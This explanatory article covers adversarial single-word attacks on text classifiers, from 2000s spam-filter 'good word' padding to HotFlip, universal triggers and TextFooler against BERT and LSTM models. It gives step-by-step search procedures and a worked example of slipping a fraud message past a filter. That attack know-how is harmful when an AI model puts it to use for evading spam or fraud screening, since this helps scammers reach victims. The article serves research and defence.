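# Single-word adversarial changes that fool text classifiers, and the open-source tools that test for them

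## What a text classifier does and how one word can change its answer

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, business news or technology news. Mail providers, banks and hospitals run classifiers because they receive more text than their staff can read. The label usually leads to an action, such as sending a message to the junk folder, holding a payment for an analyst, or moving a scan report up the list.

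A classifier that labels a text correctly may mislabel it after a single word is replaced, even when a human reader notices no real change of meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a review that begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" reversed the prediction of a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that underlies many text classifiers. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that putting the word "online" into business stories repeatedly caused a classifier to label them as technology stories.

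Changing one word is often enough to change a classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues ran three existing attack programs, each of which could change several words, against BERT classifiers for news topics and film reviews. Between 17% and 67% of the successful alterations changed only one word, depending on the program and the texts. In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, MIT's news account of the work, Chandler (2025) writes that one-word changes were enough "most of the time", but this is true only of the film reviews, under two of the three programs.

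### What the labels are for

In fraud screening, the text is an email, a phone message, a chat or the reference line on a payment. Spam filters separate junk from wanted mail, phishing classifiers flag messages that pretend to come from a bank or an employer to collect passwords, and scam classifiers flag messages that press the reader to send money. As a small example, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 4,459 phone messages to detect spam. It classified 551 of 558 further messages correctly, marked two harmless messages as spam and let five spam messages through.

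Banks also use classifiers to check their own output. A bank may not want its customer-service chatbot to give anything resembling financial advice, so, as Chandler describes, a classifier screens each reply before the customer gets it.

In medicine, a classifier may attach a diagnosis code to a discharge note, separate radiology reports that mention a suspicious finding from those that don't, or search thousands of abstracts for papers that belong in an evidence review. Few people have a motive to trick such a system. The more obvious worry is that two doctors will describe the same finding in different words and get different labels.

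Large language models can do all of these jobs too, but they are slow and expensive for a yes-or-no question. Roitman (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a specialised classifier takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large generative model takes half a second to five seconds and costs 40 to 400 times as much. These figures are rough and depend heavily on hardware and text length, but they explain why small classifiers are still used in email filters and chatbots.

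### From words to a label

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first splits the text into units and looks each one up in a list. Older systems used a dictionary of whole words and assigned any word missing from it, including any misspelling, to a single "unknown" entry. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) deliberately exploited this weakness. BERT and its relatives use word pieces instead, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" plus "less", and puts BERT's list at about 30,500 pieces.

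Each piece then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model. In the standard version of BERT, the list has 768 numbers. Twelve layers revise each embedding based on the pieces around it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "transfer" than beside "river". BERT also places a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker's final embedding serves as a summary of the whole text. The classification step, set out in *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025), multiplies this summary by a table of learned weights with one row per label, which gives one raw score for each label. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

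The last step turns probabilities into an action. With several labels, the classifier normally outputs the one with the highest probability. With two, the operator can choose a decision threshold, the probability above which a message counts as fraud. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest messages. Some operators leave messages with intermediate probabilities unclassified. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a commercial phishing detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

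### A toy fraud score

A much simpler classifier shows how one word can matter so much. Suppose that a fraud filter gives each word a fixed weight, adds the weights up and starts from a bias, a constant that keeps most messages below the line. The numbers here are invented. The bias is −2.0, and the weights are 1.2 for "urgent", 0.9 for "wire", 0.6 for "transfer" and 0.1 for "bank". For the message "Urgent wire transfer" the score is

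−2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7.

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is softmax for two labels, turns 0.7 into a probability of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter stops the message. Now write "bank" for "wire":

−2.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = −0.1.

The probability drops to 0.48 and the message passes, although "urgent bank transfer" asks for much the same thing.

Training sets weights to predict labels, so near-synonyms such as "wire" and "bank" can get different weights. If "wire" appeared mostly in fraudulent messages and "bank" appeared in all kinds, "wire" gets the higher weight. The result also depends on how far the score is above the threshold. The original message scored only 0.7 above it, so removing the contribution of either "urgent" or "wire" was enough to bring the score below the threshold, while removing that of "transfer" was not. A message with a score of 2.0 would still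 be flagged after any single replacement, because the largest weight is 1.2 and no word has a negative weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the altered message too, but would also cause more false alarms.

In BERT, a word's contribution depends on the words around it rather than on a fixed weight. This makes it harder to predict the effect of a swap and to list the classifier's weak spots. But as with fixed weights, the label still depends on which side of a threshold the score falls.

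### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the correct label stays the same. For a single-word perturbation, which replaces exactly one word, Xu and colleagues require that the altered sentence be fluent, stay close in meaning to the original, and receive a prediction that differs from the true label.

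An adversarial change must leave the correct label the same, because otherwise the classifier's new prediction may be correct. Researchers usually try to ensure this by preserving the text's meaning, which is reasonable for spam or film reviews. But this can fail, as Morris and colleagues point out. If a classifier separates modern English from Early Modern English, swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

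The idea came to text from work on images, where a "slight" change is easy to define. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one a little. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the usual formal condition, which is that the distance between the original and the altered image must not exceed a small bound, ε. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the difference.

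There is no word halfway between "wire" and "bank", and a reader who compares the two messages will see the change at once. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how small a change is, and most researchers use meaning instead. Li and colleagues replace the condition used for images with a requirement that a similarity function stay above a bound. Xu and colleagues accept a change only if the cosine between the embeddings of the two sentences exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way.

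Such scores only approximate meaning, and they can mislead. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Li and colleagues found that in some embedding models the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better". Researchers came to dispute how often the accepted alterations keep their meaning.

An attacker may also have to preserve more than meaning. Morris and colleagues list grammar, overlap in spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They illustrate the last with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps its meaning if it begins "Am I gonna compare thee", but readers would suspect that someone had changed it. Which conditions apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs clean grammar, whereas people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't care.

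Hummel and colleagues tested both an image classifier and a text classifier. Their digit-recognition network fell from 98.63% accuracy to 32.47% under the stronger of two attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their spam classifier never changed a label from spam to harmless when tested with swaps such as "netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. They describe vulnerability as strongly dependent on the type of data. However, they also make clear that they computed the image changes from the network's internals to do as much damage as possible, while they fixed the text changes in advance without any search. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that text classifiers are sturdier than image classifiers, and the spam result is little guide to what a determined attacker could do.

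### What the attacker knows and wants

All of these attacks change the text submitted to a trained classifier, called the target classifier. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem. NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the classifier's internals. With the toy filter, the attacker reads the weights and looks for the easiest word to replace. With a neural network, the attacker computes gradients, which estimate how the score would change if an embedding changed. Attackers seldom have such access to a real bank's filter. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

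A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs. Each text the attacker submits is a query. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how much each matters. Deleting "urgent" from the toy message lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.38, deleting "wire" lowers it to 0.45, and deleting "transfer" lowers it only to 0.52, so the attacker knows to work on "urgent". If the filter returns only "stopped" or "passed", the same three queries show that "urgent" and "wire" matter, but not which matters more. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack. Many commercial services return these scores. Li and colleagues describe a sentiment service that gave a confidence value for each of its three labels, adding up to 1.

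Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a label chosen beforehand. The difference disappears when there are only two labels, as in most fraud filters.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of the weakness is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = texts for which the attack finds an accepted adversarial example / texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

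The attack success rate (ASR) counts only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only those texts so that the classifier's ordinary errors would not inflate the rate. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 720 of those 900. The ASR is 80%. Some researchers instead report accuracy after the attack, which is 18% in this example because 180 of the 1,000 texts still get the right label.

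*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that one neural classifier's accuracy fell from 76.83% to 27.58% under an older attack called BAE and to 5.82% under a new one, GAversary. These drops correspond to attack success rates (ASRs) of about 64% and 92%. But GAversary altered about 21% of the words and BAE about 13%, so part of the difference comes from GAversary being allowed to change more words. An ASR means little without the rules on what the attack may change and how similar the result must be to the original. It also counts a text once whether one word in the vocabulary or thousands could change the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues later tried to address this with measures for individual words.

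### Attacks, ordinary wording and changed labels

A fraudster who tries twenty phrasings and sends the one that passes is attacking the filter. A customer in London who writes "urgent bank transfer" because people there say "bank transfer" is not, even though the filter receives the same words and returns the same 0.48. An attacker searches for the worst case for each text, while ordinary writers use many phrasings, most of which the classifier labels correctly. An ASR of 80% therefore means that the search succeeded on 80% of the texts attacked, not that 80% of reworded messages get the wrong label.

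DistilBERT kept its spam labels when Hummel and colleagues made preset changes to a handful of messages. Xu and colleagues instead searched for a single word change that would alter DistilBERT's label, and found one for at least 73% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. The two tests used texts and kinds of change too different for a clean comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a few harmless typos as proof of robustness.

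Some small edits do change the correct answer. "New evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" differ by one word, and a classifier that gave both reports the same label would be dangerous. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write such edits for ten data sets. In one, an astronaut's career follows a normal progression "once" she was picked by NASA; replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. Performance on the edited texts fell by as much as 25%. They call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of their own, because a classifier should keep its label on an adversarial example but change it on one of their edits. Training a classifier to ignore single words would therefore reduce its errors on adversarial examples but increase its errors on edits like these.

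## From spam filters to gradient-guided word swaps, 2004 to 2019

The spam filters of the early 2000s worked much like the toy fraud filter, except that they got their weights by counting words in labelled mail. The most popular kind was the naive Bayes filter. It is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within spam and within legitimate mail, so "wire" counts the same beside "transfer" as beside "fence". In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote the filter's total as a sum of log-odds:

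log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the total. A word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts the same amount, and a word equally common in both adds nothing.

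A spammer can bring the total below the filter's threshold without removing anything, by adding enough innocent words to cancel out a word like "Viagra". Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack.

Repeating a single innocent word could get spam past the filter POPFile, because it counted every repetition separately. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) demonstrated this by adding the word "one" 1,000 times to an advert for cheap drugs that POPFile had rated 99.98% likely to be spam. "One" was almost neutral, with a spam probability of 0.464, so each copy lowered the log-odds of spam by only 0.14. Together, the 1,000 copies lowered them by 143, from 8.7 to −134, and the message got through. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough. The flaw was easy to fix, for example by capping the number of times a word can count.

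### Which words to add

Spammers first tried adding random dictionary words, which mostly failed. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports that only 0.04% of the messages he padded this way got past POPFile. Lowd and Meek found that random words made a message look more like spam. Legitimate mail uses a fairly narrow vocabulary, and spammers had already used so many random words that rare ones had become a sign of spam.

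Common words worked better, but not against every filter. For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short spam message with words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, caught them all. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test because the messages had almost no header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

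Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, wrote in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the jargon of their job. These differ for each recipient, and a spammer can't know them. This suggests that good word attacks would work poorly against a filter that learns from one person's mail, but the argument is much weaker for a filter that serves a whole company or mail provider. Lowd and Meek tested the second kind. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and asked how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

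They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter. Both add up one weight per word, but the maximum entropy filter sets all its weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. The table shows how many added words were needed, with the number of queries in brackets.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
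| Takes the first good words that queries reveal | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

An attacker who can't query the filter guesses by picking words that are common in ordinary text but rare in spam, which anyone can collect. The top row shows the results for the most effective source of ordinary text in each case. An attacker without queries wouldn't know which source to use. Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where the attack needed 735 words.

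The query attack needs only the filter's label. The attacker takes one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks, and any word that gets it through is a good word. To find the strongest good words, the attacker first adds a spam-like word to that version, so that only a good word with a larger weight can get it through.

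The attacker needs to make the sixty thousand queries only once. Each word has the same weight in every message, so the same list works on all of the attacker's spam. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to attack with queries because it put very large weights on a few words. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail could move the median blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist an attack.

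### Retraining, and spam filtering as a game

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their query attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages in which the spam contained the added words, giving these messages extra weight. Afterwards the filters blocked about as much of the padded spam as they had of the original spam, because the added words no longer indicated legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek describe the experiment as preliminary. The remedy depends on operators retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which they "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

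Retraining can also backfire. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam messages, each padded with 1,000 copies of "thanks", "next" or "end", and then corrected the filter by marking them as spam. POPFile then blocked a harmless note that thanked the recipient for his mail and promised to look at it next week. They had chosen the three words with that note in mind, but a spammer who sends hundreds of padded messages could use the same words by chance.

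In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already tried to work out this back-and-forth in advance by treating spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. In their model, every change to a message has a cost for the spammer and lowers the log-odds that the message is spam by a known amount. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and gives up if that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, calls this the pioneering approach.

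One of their tests is an early version of the word swaps that later researchers used on neural networks. The spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. A naive Bayes filter that had missed 94 of 481 spam messages now missed 408. When the spammer could instead add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. Synonyms did less damage, presumably because most words have only a few of them, while an added word can be anything.

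Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for these attacks. For each incoming message, it estimates the total probability of all the spam messages that the spammer would have rewritten into it, and uses this in place of the ordinary probability. The filter missed 164 spam messages under the synonym attack and 93 under the added-word attack, and it blocked at most one of the 2,412 legitimate messages. When both sides kept adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Words used as padding became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they no longer indicated spam.

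These results assume that the filter and the spammer have complete information about each other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and designed their query methods to work without it.

### Gradients in place of weights

A neural classifier has no fixed weight for each word, so an attacker has to estimate a word's effect separately in each text. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses gradients to make this estimate.

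Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted attacks on image classifiers to text. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word by an embedding of 128 numbers. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number would make the current label less likely. Changing the numbers this way usually produces an embedding that doesn't belong to any word, so they searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose embedding differed from the original word's in directions closest to those given by the gradient. They substituted that word and repeated the process with other words in the review until the label changed.

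Papernot and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier on all 2,000 reviews they tried, with an average of nine changes in a review of 71 words. But the classifier had been trained on those reviews, and it got only 78% of unseen, unaltered reviews right. The altered texts also read poorly. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Papernot and colleagues left improving the grammar to future work.

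### The estimate behind HotFlip

Papernot and colleagues used only the direction of the gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) also used the gradient's size, to estimate how much each possible swap would increase the classifier's loss. Daniel Lowd, who had studied good words twelve years earlier, co-wrote *HotFlip*.

The method starts from the loss, L, which measures how badly the classifier does on a text. For a classifier it is normally −log of the probability given to the correct label, so an attacker wants to increase it. Let e_a be the embedding of the word *a* that now stands at position *i*, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. By the definition of a gradient, if the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about δ · g_i, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up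 the results. Replacing *a* by another word *b* changes the embedding by e_b − e_a. So

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g_i.

Ebrahimi and colleagues instead represent a word as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a 1 at the word itself. Swapping *a* for *b* subtracts 1 at *a*'s entry and adds 1 at *b*'s, so the estimated change in loss is the derivative at *b*'s entry minus the derivative at *a*'s. The two versions are equivalent because a network gets a word's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the method to generate training examples, gives the one-hot version for whole words.

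The toy fraud filter shows how accurate the estimate is. Each word's embedding in that filter is a single number, its weight. For "urgent wire transfer" the loss is −ln 0.67, or 0.40, and the gradient is −0.33 at every position. Replacing "wire" (0.9) with "bank" (0.1) should raise the loss by (0.1 − 0.9) × (−0.33), or 0.27. The true increase is 0.34. The estimate is too low because the loss gets steeper as the score falls, but it still puts all the swaps in the right order, since a lower score always means a higher loss. With a neural network, the order may be wrong. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and a word swap often isn't small, so the attacker has to check the result.

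The search goes as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the text and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run one backward pass, the calculation that networks also use in training, which works back from the loss through the layers and gives the gradient at every position in the text.
3. For every position and every word in the vocabulary, compute the estimate above.
4. Throw out the swaps that break the rules on meaning and grammar, and make the remaining swap with the highest estimate.
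5. Run the classifier on the altered text. If the label is still correct and the rules allow another change, start again from the altered text.

One backward pass is enough to rank all the swaps because the gradient g_i depends only on the original text. The candidate word enters the calculation only through its embedding, which the attacker already has. A 20-word sentence and a 10,000-word vocabulary give about 200,000 possible swaps, and testing each one directly would take a separate run of the classifier. HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and 200,000 short multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly.

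When several changes are allowed, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. SP-Attack, a program Xu and colleagues later wrote to find single-word changes, uses the same estimate.

### What HotFlip found

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that process text character by character. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, the beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when the wrong label had to have a confidence of at least 0.9. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy on the same task was 87.5% on clean stories and 85.7% on altered ones.

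The results for whole words were much weaker. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier, allowing a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't allow swaps that replaced common function words such as "the" or changed a word to another form of itself. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In a lukewarm review that called a film "intermittently pleasing", replacing "pleasing" with "satisfying" was enough to fool the classifier. Another example replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that praised only the film's name and criticised the film itself. They concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much threat to word-level classifiers.

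That conclusion depends heavily on the rules. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 between the original word and its replacement leaves few candidates for most words and none for many. Xu and colleagues later applied the same threshold to whole sentences, which is easier to meet when only one word changes, and found single-word changes that worked for most of the sentences they tried. They also attacked different classifiers, so the two results don't show how much of the gap comes from the rules. Still, the 2% is better read as the success rate of a strict search than as a measure of the classifier's robustness.

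### One word for every text

HotFlip searches for a new swap for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for a word or short phrase that would work on any text, which they call a universal trigger. The attacker puts the trigger in front of the text rather than replacing a word, so a one-word trigger isn't strictly a single-word perturbation, but the search is nearly the same as HotFlip's.

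The attacker chooses a target label and looks for the trigger that minimises the average loss for that label over a whole data set:

trigger = the words **t** that minimise the average of L(target label, f(**t** followed by the text)).

To search for a one-word trigger, the attacker first puts "the" in front of every text in a batch. The attacker computes the gradient at that position for each text, averages the gradients, and uses the HotFlip estimate to rank the whole vocabulary. The attacker then tries the top candidates (40, in the main experiment) on the batch, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and continues with further batches until the trigger stops improving. A longer trigger is more effective but easier to notice.

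The best three-word trigger Wallace and colleagues found for making a film-review classifier label positive reviews as negative was "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. They excluded openly positive or negative words from the search because putting "awful" in front of a review would not reveal a flaw in the classifier.

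The most striking result came from natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". It must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Wallace and colleagues tested three classifiers on SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. The classifiers labelled between 89% and 91% of the entailment pairs correctly, but adding "nobody" to the start of each hypothesis cut their accuracy on those pairs to 0.5% or less. One classifier labelled 99.43% of the altered pairs as contradictions.

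These figures may overstate the share of true errors, because the added word might change the correct label. "Nobody" is a negation, so a human reader who saw it in front of a hypothesis might also decide that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Wallace and colleagues scored the answers against the original labels and report no check with human readers. "Sad", "scared" and "championship" are not negations, yet they lowered accuracy almost as much, to between 0.06% and 1.51%. They could still add a claim that the premise doesn't support, which would make "neutral" the correct answer, and the classifiers did mostly switch to "neutral". However, it is hard to believe that one added word changes the correct answer in 99% of cases.

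The film-review triggers have a different weakness because they are gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can easily detect a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports effective triggers that look natural to people.

### Chance associations between words and labels

Wallace and colleagues argue that the inference triggers work because the classifiers have learned accidental associations between words and labels, which come from how people made the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had described these associations a year earlier. SNLI's makers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind, and the workers took shortcuts. For a contradiction, they often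 added a negation such as "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many premises described photographs of dogs, so "cat" also became a sign of contradiction. For an entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal".

Gururangan and colleagues showed how well these habits predict the label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Three leading inference models that saw both sentences scored 85% to 87% overall, but only 69% to 73% on the pairs the simple classifier got wrong.

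To rank the words, they used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing "nobody" are. The PMI of "nobody" with contradiction is then log (0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. Apart from adjustments for rare words, a word's log-odds in a naive Bayes spam filter equal its PMI with spam minus its PMI with legitimate mail. "Nobody" is therefore evidence for the label "contradiction" in much the same way that a "good word" is evidence for legitimate mail.

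The triggers fit this explanation well. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other triggers rank in the top few per cent for the label they produce. This correlation could be a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues also ran a test without the gradient search. They took words with a high PMI straight from the data and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. Accuracy for one classifier fell from 89% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is the best evidence for their account, because they chose the words without using the classifier.

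PMI doesn't explain everything. "Adoptive" was among the triggers for "neutral", although its PMI with that label is higher than that of only about a quarter of all words. Contradiction pairs were also much harder to attack, with accuracy staying between 61% and 80%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers recognise entailment partly by the number of words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger can't increase for every pair. When they attacked systems that answer questions about a passage, triggers built from high-PMI words did little better than inserting the desired answer on its own.

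Removing the associations from the data is difficult. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a misleading clue for those. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model trained only on SNLI hypotheses still relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to identify contradictions.

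### Who could find the words

By 2019 there was good evidence that a single word could change a neural classifier's answer, but finding that word efficiently seemed to require the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a 2020 survey, lists both HotFlip and universal triggers as white-box methods. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that white-box attacks reveal much larger weaknesses than black-box ones. In their tests, HotFlip did far more damage than an attacker who tried random letters and checked the output.

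Universal triggers had already weakened this reassurance. Wallace and colleagues used two of their three classifiers to find inference triggers, but on entailment pairs the triggers reduced the third classifier's accuracy the most. An attacker could therefore train a classifier, find a trigger that fools it and use that trigger against someone else's classifier. However, all three classifiers were trained on the same data, and an attacker may not have the target's training data, since a bank, for example, doesn't publish the messages it uses to train its fraud filter.

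Attackers could also search for words by querying the classifier, as Lowd and Meek had done. Lowd and Meek could use the results of 60,000 queries in millions of messages because a good word worked in every message. With a neural classifier, a word that changes the label of one text may have no effect on the next, so an attacker has to search again for each text and is limited to far fewer queries per search.

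## Finding the word by querying the classifier, 2018 to 2021

A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has 1,000 single-word variants, few enough for an attacker to submit them all. The search gets hard when one change isn't enough. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T replacements for each, which is more than 10^34 for the same sentence. The black-box attacks published from 2018 onwards are mostly different ways of searching these versions with a few hundred or a few thousand queries. Most rely on the classifier's probabilities.

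### Breeding altered texts

In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones. To make a single change, their program picks a word at random and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in a table of counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. The program drops neighbours that are too far away and uses a language model to pick the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then submits the text with each of the four to the classifier and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

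The program makes 60 altered texts this way. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the one with the highest probability of the wrong label and replaces the rest. To make each replacement, it picks two parent texts, favouring those with a higher probability of the wrong label, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and makes one further change. The attack fails if it needs more than 20 generations or has to change more than 20% of the words.

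The target was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Making one change after another without breeding succeeded on only 52%. The attack also succeeded on 70% of inference pairs, although the hypotheses averaged nine words and it could change at most a quarter of the words in each. The premise of one pair described a runner striving for the finish line. Replacing only "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the classifier's prediction from entailment (86% confidence) to contradiction (43%).

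The method is slow. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *BERT-ATTACK* that the method needed 6,493 queries and 43 minutes per film review against BERT.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random choice of words with a ranking. Its program, TextFooler, became the attack that later researchers tried to beat.

1. Submit the text, and then submit it again with each word deleted in turn. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label:

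   importance of w = P(correct label | text) − P(correct label | text without w).

If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Discard function words such as "the" and "when", and sort the rest by importance.
3. For the most important word, find up to 50 neighbours whose counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.
4. Drop neighbours that are a different part of speech.
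5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and score the altered text's similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into one embedding. Drop candidates that score below a threshold.
6. Submit the surviving versions. If any of them change the label, output the one among those with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and repeat from step 3 with the next word.

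The toy fraud filter shows how the queries add up. As before, "urgent wire transfer" gets 0.67, and deleting each word in turn gives 0.38, 0.45 and 0.52, so after four queries "urgent" ranks first. Suppose its neighbours are "pressing", "immediate" and "urgency". TextFooler drops "urgency" because it is a noun. If "pressing" has a weight of 0.8 and "immediate" a weight of 1.0, the two altered messages get probabilities of 0.57 and 0.62. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "pressing", which gives the lower probability, and moves on to "wire". Suppose only "cable" survives TextFooler's filters there, with a weight of 0.1. "Pressing cable transfer" gets 0.38 and passes the fraud filter. The attack has used 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 queries.

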